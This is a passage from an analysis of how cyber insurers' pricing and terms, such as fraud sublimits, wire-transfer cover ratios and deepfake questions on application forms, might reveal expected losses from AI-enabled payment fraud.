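Even a well-informed insurer's overall price would be a poor measure of fraud. At the average prices in Woods and colleagues' sample, a policy combining liability, data breach, business interruption, ransomware and wire transfer cover would have cost about $15,300, and wire transfer cover made up less than 5% of that. If expected fraud losses doubled, the whole policy would cost about 5% more. Underwriters can often adjust a single factor by 25% in either direction at their own discretion, which could easily hide an increase of that size.

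### Changes in underwriting that would be informative

Terms that apply only to fraud are more useful than overall prices, and the best may be the price of fraud cover relative to the rest of the policy. In the filings from 2008 to 2018, wire transfer cover cost about 12% as much as liability cover. If new filings showed 24%, insurers would expect fraud to cost twice as much as before, relative to liability. Competition and cheap reinsurance tend to lower both prices together, so much of their effect cancels out. Researchers would still need to check the ratio against the price of other types of cover, because the recent increase in lawsuits could raise liability prices and hide a rise in fraud.

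| Change | What it would suggest | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Lower fraud sublimits while other limits stay the same | Insurers expect more frequent or larger thefts | A reinsurer demanded it |
| Callbacks only to a number already on file | Criminals are getting past looser checks | The insurer lost a dispute over vague wording |
| Questions about deepfakes on application forms | Such claims have arrived, or insurers fear them | Publicity, or copying a rival's form |
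| A bigger discount for companies that phone back | Checks prevent more losses than before | An underwriter's opinion |

Insurers' application forms tend to follow past losses. The forms that Romanosky and colleagues examined covered 118 topics, and asked in detail about payment card security after a decade of data breaches. A new question about voice cloning would therefore mean more if the insurer also gave evidence for it. Insurers sometimes explain their rates to regulators, and an explanation would provide such evidence if it cited the insurer's own deepfake claims, but not if it cited a competitor.

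The last row of the table has the same weakness as comparing the claims of companies with and without callback checks. If AI raised fraud by the same percentage in both groups, the right discount would not change.

The meaning of all these changes depends on whether insurance prices are rising or falling. When prices are falling, insurers compete by offering wider cover, so an insurer that cuts its fraud sublimit risks losing customers. It would probably do so only if it expected losses it couldn't otherwise afford. The same cut in 2021, when insurers were tightening terms of every kind, would have been much weaker evidence that the insurer expected such losses. Surplus lines insurers, which make up a large part of the market, don't have to file their terms, so a researcher would need to get their policies from brokers.

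The sublimit figures so far show no such move. In 2021, brokers gave GAO $250,000 as an example of a sublimit, and in 2026, DeField and her co-authors described sublimits of $250,000 or less as common. These are impressions from different sources, and a matched set of policies might show changes that they miss. Still, if insurers had privately expected deepfakes to cause a surge in stolen payments, the fraud sublimit would have been the easiest term to cut.
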